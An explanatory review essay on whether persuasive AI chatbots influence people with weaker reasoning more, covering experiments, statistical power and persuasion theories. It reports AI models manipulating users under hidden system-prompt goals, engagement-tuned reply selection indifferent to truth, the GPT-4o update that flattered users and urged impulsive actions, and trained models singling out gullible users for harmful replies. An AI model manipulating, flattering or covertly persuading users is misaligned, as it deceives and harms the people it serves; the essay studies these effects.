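# Persuasive AI and users with weaker reasoning

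## What the question is and the terms it needs

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people use them for facts, advice and company. Conversations with them can change what people believe and, in some experiments, have changed what people do. Most of the research reports an average effect across all participants. Much less of it examines whose beliefs or behavior change most, and whether those people reason less well or dislike thinking hard.

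Two people with high blood pressure, one good at working through unfamiliar problems and one bad at it, ask the same chatbot about a herbal supplement. It falsely tells them both that anyone who takes the supplement can safely stop their tablets. Is the weaker reasoner more likely to believe this, and more likely to stop the tablets? These are separate questions, because plenty of people accept a claim and then do nothing about it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people that measured belief and action separately. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and then had the chance to commit to acting on it, first in principle and then with money.

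Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence sways a given person. It only partly determines harm, so two equally susceptible people could suffer very different amounts. Someone who would rather not think a problem through may consult the chatbot more often and so encounter more of its mistakes, and someone who believes a mistake may never have occasion to act on it.

### How a chatbot comes to influence people

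The simplest way to make a chatbot persuasive is for its operator to tell it to argue for a position in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Akbulut and colleagues tested two versions of this. Under what they call explicit steering, the prompt contained a hidden goal and told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, the prompt contained only the hidden goal and forbade the model to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A comparison group turned over one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The number of manipulative tactics in the model's messages did not reliably predict how much people were persuaded, so a study of susceptibility has to measure the people as well as the chatbot.

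A developer can also train a model for persuasiveness by adjusting it to produce more of the kinds of reply that shift people's views. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Participants' attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Bigger models were more persuasive, but training aimed at persuasion made more difference than size. Prompting a model to pack its answers with facts also made it more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to the individual had little effect. These figures are for people in general and don't measure the effect on weaker reasoners.

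A chatbot can also influence users when nobody set out to change their minds. Engagement tuning means training or designing a chatbot to raise approval, return visits or time spent. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually clear account of how to do this. The team worked on the Chai app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They took 50 million partial conversations and automatically labelled the bots' replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. They then trained a second, smaller model to estimate R(r), the probability that reply r will engage the user, given the conversation so far. The app generates several candidate replies and sends the one with the highest R(r). In tests on live users, this method lengthened conversations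 by up to 70% and raised the rate at which users came back by more than 30%. The labels did not measure whether a reply was true or did the user any good.

A common by-product of training on approval is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Its later report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Training for the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes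 together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its pre-release tests mostly looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. These results offer limited reassurance, because a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when the test is whether users are pleased.

Training of this kind could single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users would reward harmful replies, the trained model gave harmful replies to them and ordinary ones to nearly everyone else. The vulnerable users were characters written to be gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Such gullibility isn't the same as poor reasoning,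 and no real people took part, so the result shows that training can lead a model to single out some users, but not which real users it would single out.

### Persuasion, manipulation and useful correction

Persuasion is changing a belief, attitude or decision through communication that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon draws roughly this distinction. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses persuasion as the umbrella term for both "rational persuasion" and manipulation. The narrower definition suits a question about reasoning better, but it can include arguments that are open to inspection and that a weak reasoner still cannot inspect in practice. If the chatbot supports its claim about the supplement with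 a page of honest but mistaken pharmacology, the message counts as persuasion for both users, but only the strong reasoner can check it. The weak reasoner has to take it on trust, and so lacks the protection that persuasion is supposed to leave in place.

What counts as getting round someone's judgement is also hard to define. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each fits some ordinary example poorly. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, so they hardly bypass the conscious mind, and nagging need not involve any trick. The bypassing account also covers too much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often take somebody's word for things without consciously reasoning about it, and ordinary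 testimony is not usually manipulation. Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Engagement tuning makes manipulation harder to define, because people usually think of a manipulator as someone who wants something. An algorithm that tests messages and keeps the ones that hold users' attention has no such wish, and its designers may not have foreseen which messages it would keep. Some philosophers conclude that it cannot manipulate in the full sense. Others argue that the manipulation lies in carelessly using a method of influence without regard to whether it gives people good reasons. The dispute makes little difference to a user who ends up with a false belief, which is a good argument for defining manipulation by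 how the influence works rather than by intention.

Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. They hold that manipulation always wrongs people, because it subverts their ability to decide for themselves, even if it doesn't leave them worse off. Honest persuasion can also leave people worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. But much influence is welcome, as when a chatbot persuades someone to abandon a conspiracy theory or quit smoking.

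So a finding that weaker reasoners move more would not by itself be bad news. Suppose one person accepts everything a chatbot tells them, true or false, while another accepts 90% of its true claims and 30% of its false ones. The first person moves more in both cases, and ends up slightly better off if the chatbot is accurate but much worse off if it is inaccurate. A more useful measure is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is zero for the first person and 60 points for the second. A study can measure this gap only if its chatbot argues for both true and false claims.

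### What "weaker reasoning" can mean

Reasoning ability is how well a person solves unfamiliar problems. Researchers often measure it with a test of fluid intelligence, the capacity to work out something new without relying on prior knowledge. Such tests can be very short, like the one Shaw and Nave (2026) used in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which had 13 questions and a two-minute limit.

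The other usual measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, a few short problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an experiment on cooperation, included this CRT problem: the tall members of an athletics team win three times as many medals as the short members, and the team has won 60, so how many did the short members win? Most people's first thought is 20, a third of 60. The right answer is 15, because the tall members then have three times as many, 45, for a total of 60.

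Anyone who pauses to add 20 and three times 20 will see that the answer is wrong. The CRT is meant to test whether people pause like this. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) describes it as a measure of people's propensity to override an intuitive response, which makes it partly a measure of habit. The test also requires some arithmetic. Someone who answers 12 may have checked and miscalculated, or guessed, so the medal study counted intuitive answers separately from correct ones. The original problems are so widely used that many participants in online studies have seen them before, and researchers keep having to write new versions.

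Need for cognition is a motive, defined as how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people about themselves, whereas the CRT and tests of fluid intelligence give people problems to solve. Clever people can be low in need for cognition, and many people who love hard problems aren't especially good at solving them.

Education and subject knowledge are different again. A cardiac nurse with an ordinary score on a fluid intelligence test would probably spot the false claim about the supplement at once, while a brilliant mathematician might not. Even so, feeling knowledgeable may not help much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions about physics, logic and probability with an adviser, usually a chatbot, instructed to argue for a particular answer.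 People who rated themselves more expert were more accurate at the start but no harder to persuade. Because these were self-ratings, and only 3% of them were "advanced", we can conclude little about real experts from this finding.

Weaker reasoning can also come from impairment or immaturity. A child, a person with dementia and a person having a psychotic episode may all reason less well than a healthy adult, but the causes differ, and the law often protects such groups separately. Most experiments recruit students or adults from online panels, so their findings about low scorers do not carry over to a ten-year-old.

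These traits are only weakly correlated. In their first experiment, with 359 people, Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence, need for cognition, trust in AI and the desire for definite answers. The correlations between them ranged from -0.19 to 0.18. A correlation of 0.19 means that one trait accounts for under 4% of the variation in the other. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because short tests weaken measured correlations and a university laboratory probably draws people with a narrower range of ability than the general public. But it would still be a mistake to treat a result about need for cognition as one about intelligence.

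None of them is the same as gullibility, either. In three of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire designed to measure how persuadable people are. It predicted little within single experiments. When they pooled all three, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 4 percentage points more success for the persuader, and most of that came from the questions about need for cognition. Since a questionnaire designed to measure persuadability predicts so little, a test of medal arithmetic is unlikely to predict who will be persuaded.

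### What the evidence has to decide

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that makes an effect larger or smaller. There are at least three possible expectations about whether reasoning ability moderates a chatbot's influence, and in which direction.

The most obvious hypothesis is that weaker reasoners change their views more because they are less likely to notice the flaw in a bad argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if manipulation is a kind of trickery, less intellectually sophisticated people should be easier to trick. A motivational version of the hypothesis fits what Jones and colleagues saw. To resist their chatbot, people had to follow and answer a fluent, fact-heavy case, and Jones and colleagues suggest that those low in need for cognition were less willing to make the effort.

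But weaker reasoners might be persuaded less, because an argument may fail on someone who doesn't understand it. This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying facts. Someone who can't follow an explanation about enzymes and blood vessels may keep taking the tablets, while a better reasoner follows it to the wrong conclusion. Or the amount of detail may impress the person who can't follow it. Theories of persuasion give reasons to expect either result, depending on the message and the circumstances.

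Reasoning ability may also matter, but less than something else about the person. Trust in AI is the leading candidate. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, so both explanations can be true, and the open question is how much each contributes. Confidence is another candidate. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were surer of their first answer were harder to shift. Yet 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Loneliness or money trouble could matter as well, particularly when the influence takes the form of pressure, and neither has much to do with how well a person reasons.

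The answer may differ by the kind of influence. Failing to follow a chatbot's argument might protect a person from being persuaded by it, but would not protect them from flattery, because understanding a compliment takes no reasoning.

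## How influence and differences in susceptibility are measured

Researchers can't observe what a person who talked to a chatbot would have thought without it, so they estimate its influence by comparing people who used it with people who didn't. Finding out who changes their mind most is harder, because it requires estimating that influence separately for different kinds of people and then comparing the estimates.

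### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on political opinions that followed the usual steps. Participants first rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a placebo conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically took about 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same position again.

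The effect of persuasion is the difference between the groups' final ratings, usually after an adjustment for where each person started. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group rises to 62 while the placebo group rises to 52. The effect is 10 points, because 2 of the 12 points would have come without persuasion. People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as having guessed the first time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that came before the conversation, including reasoning ability. Both groups also type to a partner, so the argument itself is the most likely cause of any difference.

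In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Every participant discussed an assigned issue such as climate change. Because there was no placebo group, the researchers could compare participants with one another but could not tell how far opinions would have drifted without the chatbot.

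Many experimenters also contact participants again later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited 5 to 10 months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. They point out that an effect that lasts for months is hard to attribute to participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Follow-ups also matter for comparing weaker and stronger reasoners, since both groups could change their views equally at first but revert at different rates. However, only about two-thirds of the original participants answered the 5-to-10-month follow-up. If weaker reasoners are less likely to respond, the later comparison leaves out many of the people it is meant to cover.

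### Scale points, standard deviations and people never reached

Researchers report the same effect in several units, some of which sound much more impressive than others. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The conversation moved their views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. It also shifted the share who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

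That last figure is the share of people who crossed a threshold, but some researchers also use "percentage points" for movement along a 0 to 100 scale. An average shift of 10 points on such a scale doesn't by itself show whether everyone moved by 10 or a susceptible fifth moved by 50 and the rest stayed put.

Researchers can combine studies that used different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines seven comparisons of AI and human persuaders this way. This method can mislead when researchers compare groups of people. Suppose weak and strong reasoners both move by 10 points, but the standard deviation is 20 points for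 the weak reasoners' ratings and 25 for the strong reasoners'. Dividing each group's effect by its own standard deviation gives 0.5 for the weak reasoners and 0.4 for the strong reasoners, so the weak reasoners seem more susceptible even though both groups moved by the same amount.

Outside paid conversations, many people assigned to a persuasive chatbot never see its argument. Velez and colleagues gave another group a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, four in ten of these people never saw basic income mentioned. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, counting those it never reached, was 0.034 standard deviations.

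The intention-to-treat analysis includes even people who never saw the argument, because the people who did see it had chosen to talk about jobs, money and the like, and may differ from everyone else in the study. Comparing only them with the whole control group would lose the benefit of random assignment. To estimate the effect on people who saw the argument because of their assignment, researchers usually divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference that assignment made to exposure. Assignment raised the share of people who saw the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This assumes that the hidden instructions affected people's views only through conversations in which the chatbot made the argument.

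A regulator who wants to know what would happen if a company secretly used its chatbot to persuade users needs the intention-to-treat effect, but this figure can mislead as a measure of susceptibility. Suppose an argument moves everyone who reads it by 10 points, but reaches 60% of weak reasoners and 30% of strong ones because weak reasoners ask the chatbot about more things. The intention-to-treat effects, which average over people who read the argument and people who didn't, would be 6 points for weak reasoners and 3 for strong ones, even though the two groups are equally susceptible.

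### What counts as being influenced

Most experimenters ask people for their attitudes, because ratings are easy to collect and pick up small changes. A few ask people how much they think they have changed, which is a much weaker measure. Carrillo and colleagues asked participants how strong their original arguments now seemed and, separately, how far the conversation had altered their views. Many reported some change of view while staying about as convinced as before. These self-reports depend on people noticing and remembering their earlier opinions, and reflective people may be better at that or more willing to admit to a change. A correlation between a thinking style and self-reported change could therefore reflect a difference in reporting. Hölbling and colleagues had a similar worry about asking whether a message seems persuasive, and preferred measures closer to behaviour where a study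 offered them.

Questions with a known answer are especially useful for this subject because researchers can tell whether someone was right to change their mind. Jones and colleagues recorded whether participants adopted the adviser's answer and how far their confidence moved towards it. They also allowed for guessing by assuming that someone with confidence c in one of two answers, where c runs from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. A person who is 20% confident would then have a 40% chance of switching anyway, so an adviser who persuades 60% of such people has added 20 percentage points.

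If an adviser always disagrees with the participant on a question with two possible answers, it is right whenever the participant is wrong. Weak reasoners are wrong more often, so they would hear more true arguments and might switch more often for good reasons. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem on the question that mattered most by choosing at random whether it would be one the participant had got right or wrong.

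Behaviour is harder to measure but closer to what people worry about. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted participants as signing a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. In the contest between human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a real £1 bonus. Carrillo and colleagues asked how people would divide an imaginary €100, so a generous answer cost them nothing.

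Results for attitudes may not carry over to behaviour. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of the chatbot and then eight persuasion strategies. How much a chatbot changed attitudes was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it produced (0.05 and 0.18 in the two comparisons). With so few versions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The correlations also compare chatbots rather than people, so they don't show that the individuals who changed their minds failed to act. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who did. Reasoning ability, like prior support, could go with more influence on one outcome and less on the other.

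### Testing whether weaker reasoners change more

To test a moderator, a researcher measures the trait before the conversation and then checks whether the conversation's effect depends on it. The simplest way is to split participants at the median score on a reasoning test and estimate the effect in each half. Suppose the chatbot moves the weaker half by 12 points and the stronger half by 8, each compared with its own placebo group. The average effect is 10 points, and the difference between the halves, called an interaction, is 4 points.

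The average effect is fairly easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 25 points and 200 people are split evenly between two groups, the standard error, which is roughly how far chance typically throws an estimate off, is 25 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 3.5 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the customary 5% threshold, this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or about 10 points here, so about 200 people are enough to detect a 10-point effect.

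The 4-point difference is calculated from four averages instead of two, and each has its own error. Splitting the same 200 people into four groups of 50 gives a standard error of 25 × √(4/50), or about 7.1 points, which is larger than the difference itself. For the difference to equal 2.8 standard errors, the standard error must fall to about 1.4 points. That requires about 1,225 people per group, or 4,900 in total.

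| What the researcher wants to detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average effect of the conversation | 10 points | about 200 |
| Difference between weaker and stronger halves | 4 points | about 4,900 |

This is 25 times as many people, because the doubled standard error multiplies the required sample by four and looking for an effect 2.5 times smaller multiplies it by a further 6.25. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) uses the same arithmetic for its rule of thumb, but assumes an interaction half the size of the average effect.

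A study of 200 people would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the 4-point difference, so a small study that finds no difference between weak and strong reasoners is very little evidence that none exists. A positive result from such a study would also be unreliable, because the estimated difference would have to be about 14 points to be significant, more than three times the true difference.

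Researchers can reduce the required sample of 4,900 people in several ways. If people's first ratings correlate at 0.7 with their second, adjusting for the first roughly halves the sample. Using exact test scores instead of splitting people into halves reduces it by about another third, provided that susceptibility changes steadily with the score. Researchers could also give a short reasoning test to a large pool and invite back only the top and bottom fifths. If susceptibility changes steadily and scores follow a bell curve, the 4-point difference between halves becomes about 7 points between these fifths, and 1,600 people would be enough even without the other reductions. If a poor reasoning test puts enough people in the wrong half to shrink the apparent difference from 4 points to 3, the required sample rises from 4,900 to about 8,700.

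Even a well-measured difference in susceptibility wouldn't show that weak reasoning caused it. Researchers can randomly assign people to conversations but not to levels of reasoning ability, and weaker reasoners may also differ in age, schooling or trust in AI.

### Common mistakes

A common error is to test each half separately and compare whether the results are statistically significant. In the 200-person example, the standard error within each half is 5 points. The 12-point effect in the weaker half is significant and the 8-point effect in the stronger half is not, so a careless researcher reports that the chatbot persuades only weak reasoners. But chance could easily produce the 4-point difference between them. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives this error as one reason so many small studies seem to find interactions.

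Testing many moderators and reporting only the significant ones can produce false findings. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether any of 14 characteristics altered AI's advantage over human persuaders. If none had mattered and the tests were independent, there would still have been about an even chance of at least one falling below the 5% threshold. They had specified the characteristics beforehand and corrected for the number of tests. People's initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue remained significant. Velez and colleagues corrected for 17 subgroups. They estimated an effect nearly three times as large among people who trusted the chatbot as among those who didn't, but even this difference was compatible with chance.

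Carrillo and colleagues searched 58 possible predictors and put the promising ones into a second statistical model. They take the agreement between the two methods as a sign that the results are robust. But both methods used the same 770 people, so a chance pattern in that sample could show up in both, and a new sample would be a much better check.

People who start near either end of an attitude scale have little room to move further that way, which limits the change a study can measure. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100, for example, can't rise by 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why initial attitude mattered in their results. Reasoning tests also have a floor, so if a third of participants get every problem wrong, researchers can't tell which of them are somewhat weak at reasoning and which are very weak. The very weak may be the people most at risk.

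Unsure people are easier to persuade, so if weak reasoners have less settled opinions on a topic, they will look more susceptible whether or not they are worse at judging the argument. Counting how many people change sides makes this problem worse, because a 10-point shift on a 100-point scale moves someone at 45 past the midpoint but leaves someone at 20 on the same side. Researchers can compare people who started with the same opinion and confidence, but this may remove part of the effect they want to measure, since poor reasoning may be why some of those people were unsure.

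Inattentive participants can bias the result in either direction. People who click at random will do badly on a reasoning test and may also ignore the chatbot, which makes weak reasoners look hard to persuade. People who agree with whatever they saw last will make weak reasoners look gullible. Researchers can exclude inattentive participants, and Jones and colleagues dropped 17 of the 140 students in their first experiment, 14 of them for failing a simple check question. Such checks may also remove some people who were paying attention but found the question hard. A sensible approach is to run the checks before the conversation and report the results with and without the people who failed.

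The hardest problem to fix is who takes part. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies, all of which recruited from online panels, and the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology undergraduates. Velez and colleagues recruited more widely, emailing nearly five million registered voters, but only 4,423 enrolled. All of these studies require participants to read, type and follow instructions, often over several sessions, which will tend to keep out very weak reasoners and people with dementia or other cognitive impairments.

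Differences in susceptibility are harder to detect in a sample with a narrow range of ability. If participants vary only half as much in ability as the general public, and susceptibility changes steadily with ability, the 4-point difference shrinks to 2 points and the required sample rises to nearly 20,000. The results also may not apply to people outside that range. Students who score low compared with other students may still reason better than most people, so a weak link between ability and susceptibility among students doesn't show how susceptible someone who can't keep track of the conversation would be.

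## Theories and earlier findings on reasoning ability and persuasion

Being unable to keep track of a conversation may make someone hard to persuade. Psychologists developed a theory based on this idea decades before chatbots existed. Later theories put more weight on how much people want to think, or on what they want to believe, and make different predictions about who is easiest to influence.

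### Taking in a message and yielding to it

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire divided attitude change into two steps. People have to take in the message, which means paying attention and understanding it, and then they have to yield to it, which means accepting what it says. McGuire called the first step reception. The chance that someone's attitude changes is the product of the two:

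P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Here P(yielding) is the chance that a person accepts the message after understanding it. Reasoning ability affects the two factors in opposite ways, because a better reasoner is more likely to follow an argument but also more likely to see what is wrong with it.

Suppose a chatbot tells people with high blood pressure to replace their tablets with a herbal supplement, and argues the case in dense pharmacology. With made-up numbers, a weak reasoner has a 0.3 chance of following the argument and a 0.6 chance of then accepting it, so the chance of being misled is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A strong reasoner has a 0.9 chance of following it and a 0.3 chance of then accepting it, and so is more likely to be misled, at 0.27. A middling reasoner, with chances of 0.6 and 0.5, is the most likely to be misled, at 0.30. McGuire expected susceptibility to peak in the middle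 of the range like this.

If the chatbot explains its case again in simpler words, until the weak reasoner has a 0.8 chance of following it, that person's chance of being misled rises from 0.18 to 0.48. The strong reasoner was already likely to follow the argument, so even perfect understanding would raise that person's chance of being misled only from 0.27 to 0.30.

Chatbots can re-explain a point as often as the user likes, which a leaflet or a television advert can't do. But applying McGuire's account to chatbots is an inference, and it assumes that a simpler explanation doesn't change how likely people are to yield. A clear explanation may expose a flaw that the jargon had hidden, making them less likely to yield. In this example, the weak reasoner's chance of yielding would have to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.34 for the strong reasoner to be easier to mislead again. The chatbot can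 also answer objections, which might make strong reasoners yield more often than they would to a leaflet.

The main evidence on intelligence itself comes from Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood's 1992 review, *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability*. They pooled earlier experiments on persuasion and conformity and found that less intelligent people were, on average, easier to influence than more intelligent people. They also found that people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, a pattern that McGuire's account allows.

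The intelligence result does concern weaker reasoners, and it fits McGuire's account if nearly everyone could easily follow the messages in those experiments. People would then differ little in reception (understanding the message), and the outcome would depend on yielding (accepting it). The result is limited as evidence about chatbots. Conformity experiments test whether people go along with others, which can happen when there is no argument to understand. Schooling or confidence could also explain some of the difference between people of higher and lower intelligence. An average over many messages also doesn't show how people respond to a particular message that is hard to follow.

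*Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) proposed instead that more competent people change their minds less because they produce more counterarguments, and that competence probably doesn't work through reception (attention and comprehension). If so, the simpler explanation of the supplement would make little difference. The ability to think "but my doctor measured my blood pressure and the supplement's seller didn't" would protect the strong reasoner, but a weak reasoner might not think of that even after understanding every word.

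The political scientist John Zaller, whom Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) quote in *A Persuadable Type?*, held that people reject arguments at odds with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Their own study of 1,199 Americans examined personality and didn't measure reasoning ability. Participants gave an opinion on climate policy or trade, read a counterargument, rated how reasonable it was and then gave their opinion again. The more conscientious participants tended to find the counterargument more reasonable but were also more likely to resist it. So a user who tells a chatbot it has made a good point hasn't necessarily changed their opinion.

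### How much people think about the argument

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, the way a message persuades people depends on how much they think about its content. This thinking, called "elaboration", includes checking the reasons, comparing them with what one already knows, and looking for objections. People who elaborate a lot respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who elaborate little respond more to surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert or likeable, or how many reasons there are. Chaiken (1980) similarly distinguished systematic processing of a message from reliance on simple rules, such as trusting a message because of who sent it.

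How carefully people think through a message's arguments depends on their motivation and ability. One source of motivation is need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, review experiments in which people high in need for cognition based their attitudes on careful analysis of the arguments, while people low in it relied more on cues. Ability depends partly on knowledge. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) argued in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who know little about a subject find it hard to analyse arguments critically and so rely on cues. A cardiac nurse who dislikes effortful thinking and someone who enjoys it but knows nothing about blood pressure tablets could therefore both judge a chatbot's advice about the tablets by how professional it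 sounds.

The model does not imply that people who enjoy thinking (those high in need for cognition) are harder to persuade overall. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, strong arguments move people high in need for cognition by 16 points and weak arguments move them by 2, while the same arguments move people low in it by 11 and 7. Both groups move by 9 points on average. An experimenter who used only strong arguments would conclude that people high in need for cognition are easier to persuade, and one who used only weak arguments would conclude the opposite.

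A "strong" argument in these experiments is usually one that pre-testing has shown to produce favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully, whether or not it is true. If a chatbot builds a coherent case for a false claim from plausible details, careful reading may make the case more convincing, unless the reader has outside knowledge to test it against.

Keen thinkers have one general advantage in that they tend to hold stronger attitudes to begin with. Briñol and Petty describe a study of pairs making decisions together, in which people high in need for cognition were better at persuading their partners and at resisting persuasion by them. A keen thinker may be hard to persuade after working out a view, but easy to persuade with a good argument when the subject is new.

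According to Briñol and Petty, people low in need for cognition will still scrutinise arguments when the topic affects them personally, when the source might be untrustworthy or when the message surprises them. A person whose own medication is in question therefore has a reason to think hard, but if they try to check the pharmacology and fail, they may go back to relying on cues. People high in need for cognition may not judge arguments fairly, since a good or bad mood can bias their extra thinking.

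Briñol and Petty describe an experiment in which Klein and Webster gave participants either three or nine arguments for an answering machine, some strong and some weak. People with a high need for closure, the desire for a definite answer, responded more to the number of arguments than to their quality, while people with a low need for closure paid more attention to quality. Need for closure is a motive, so the experiment is not direct evidence about reasoning ability. But it suggests that fact-filled chatbot messages may persuade some readers because the facts are convincing and others because there are so many of them.

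More recent evidence on cues is patchy. Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion*, asked 651 people in Britain and the Arab Gulf states to imagine that a member of their online group wanted them to install an app. Each of six persuasive cues was present in one version of the request and absent in another. For social proof, for instance, about 500 group members had installed the app in one version and about five in the other. The researchers then compared each person's willingness to take the risk with and without the cue. In the British sample, need for affect (how far people seek out emotional experiences) was strongly associated with the effect of a likeable requester. Need for cognition mattered as part of a model with two other traits, which performed best for requests that invoked returning a favour.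 These results do not fit well with a simple rule that people who dislike thinking fall for every cue. The requests were imaginary and followed a warning about sharing personal information, so participants had more reason than usual to be careful.

### Careless thinking or loyal thinking

Research on false political news raises a further possibility, that people who reason well may use that ability to defend what they already believe. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. If motivated reasoning increases with ability, strong reasoners could be harder to correct than weaker ones, and easier to mislead with claims that suit their side.

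Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, give a reason why better reasoning might strengthen people's attachment to their group's beliefs. One voter's mistaken belief about gun control has almost no effect on gun policy, but a voter who voices a belief their friends reject can lose those friends' trust. So it can make sense for individuals to believe what their group believes, and people who are good with evidence are better at finding support for it. Kahan and colleagues expect this only on the few factual questions where a person's answer has become a sign of group loyalty. On other questions, such as those about antibiotics or mobile phone radiation, they expect people who are good with evidence to be more accurate.

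Their experiment gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. In a made-up example, 200 patients used a new skin cream, and 150 got better and 50 got worse. Of 100 who didn't use it, 90 got better and 10 got worse. The users did worse, since 75% of them improved, compared with 90% of the others. But the cream can seem to work if a reader looks only at the counts, because 150 is more than both 50 and 90. Other participants saw the same sort of table about cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it did harm.

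Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, helped a great deal when the table was about skin cream. About 75% of people in the top tenth of numeracy scores answered that version correctly, but only 57% of the top tenth did so when the table was about guns. Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more often partisans found the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy.

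The difference between those gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be as small as 4. The highly numerate showed a larger gap because they did much better than the less numerate when the correct answer suited them, and little better when it didn't. They did not make more mistakes than everyone else about unwelcome data. This evidence supports the claim that ability fails to protect people in some political cases, but not the stronger claim that it makes them more gullible.

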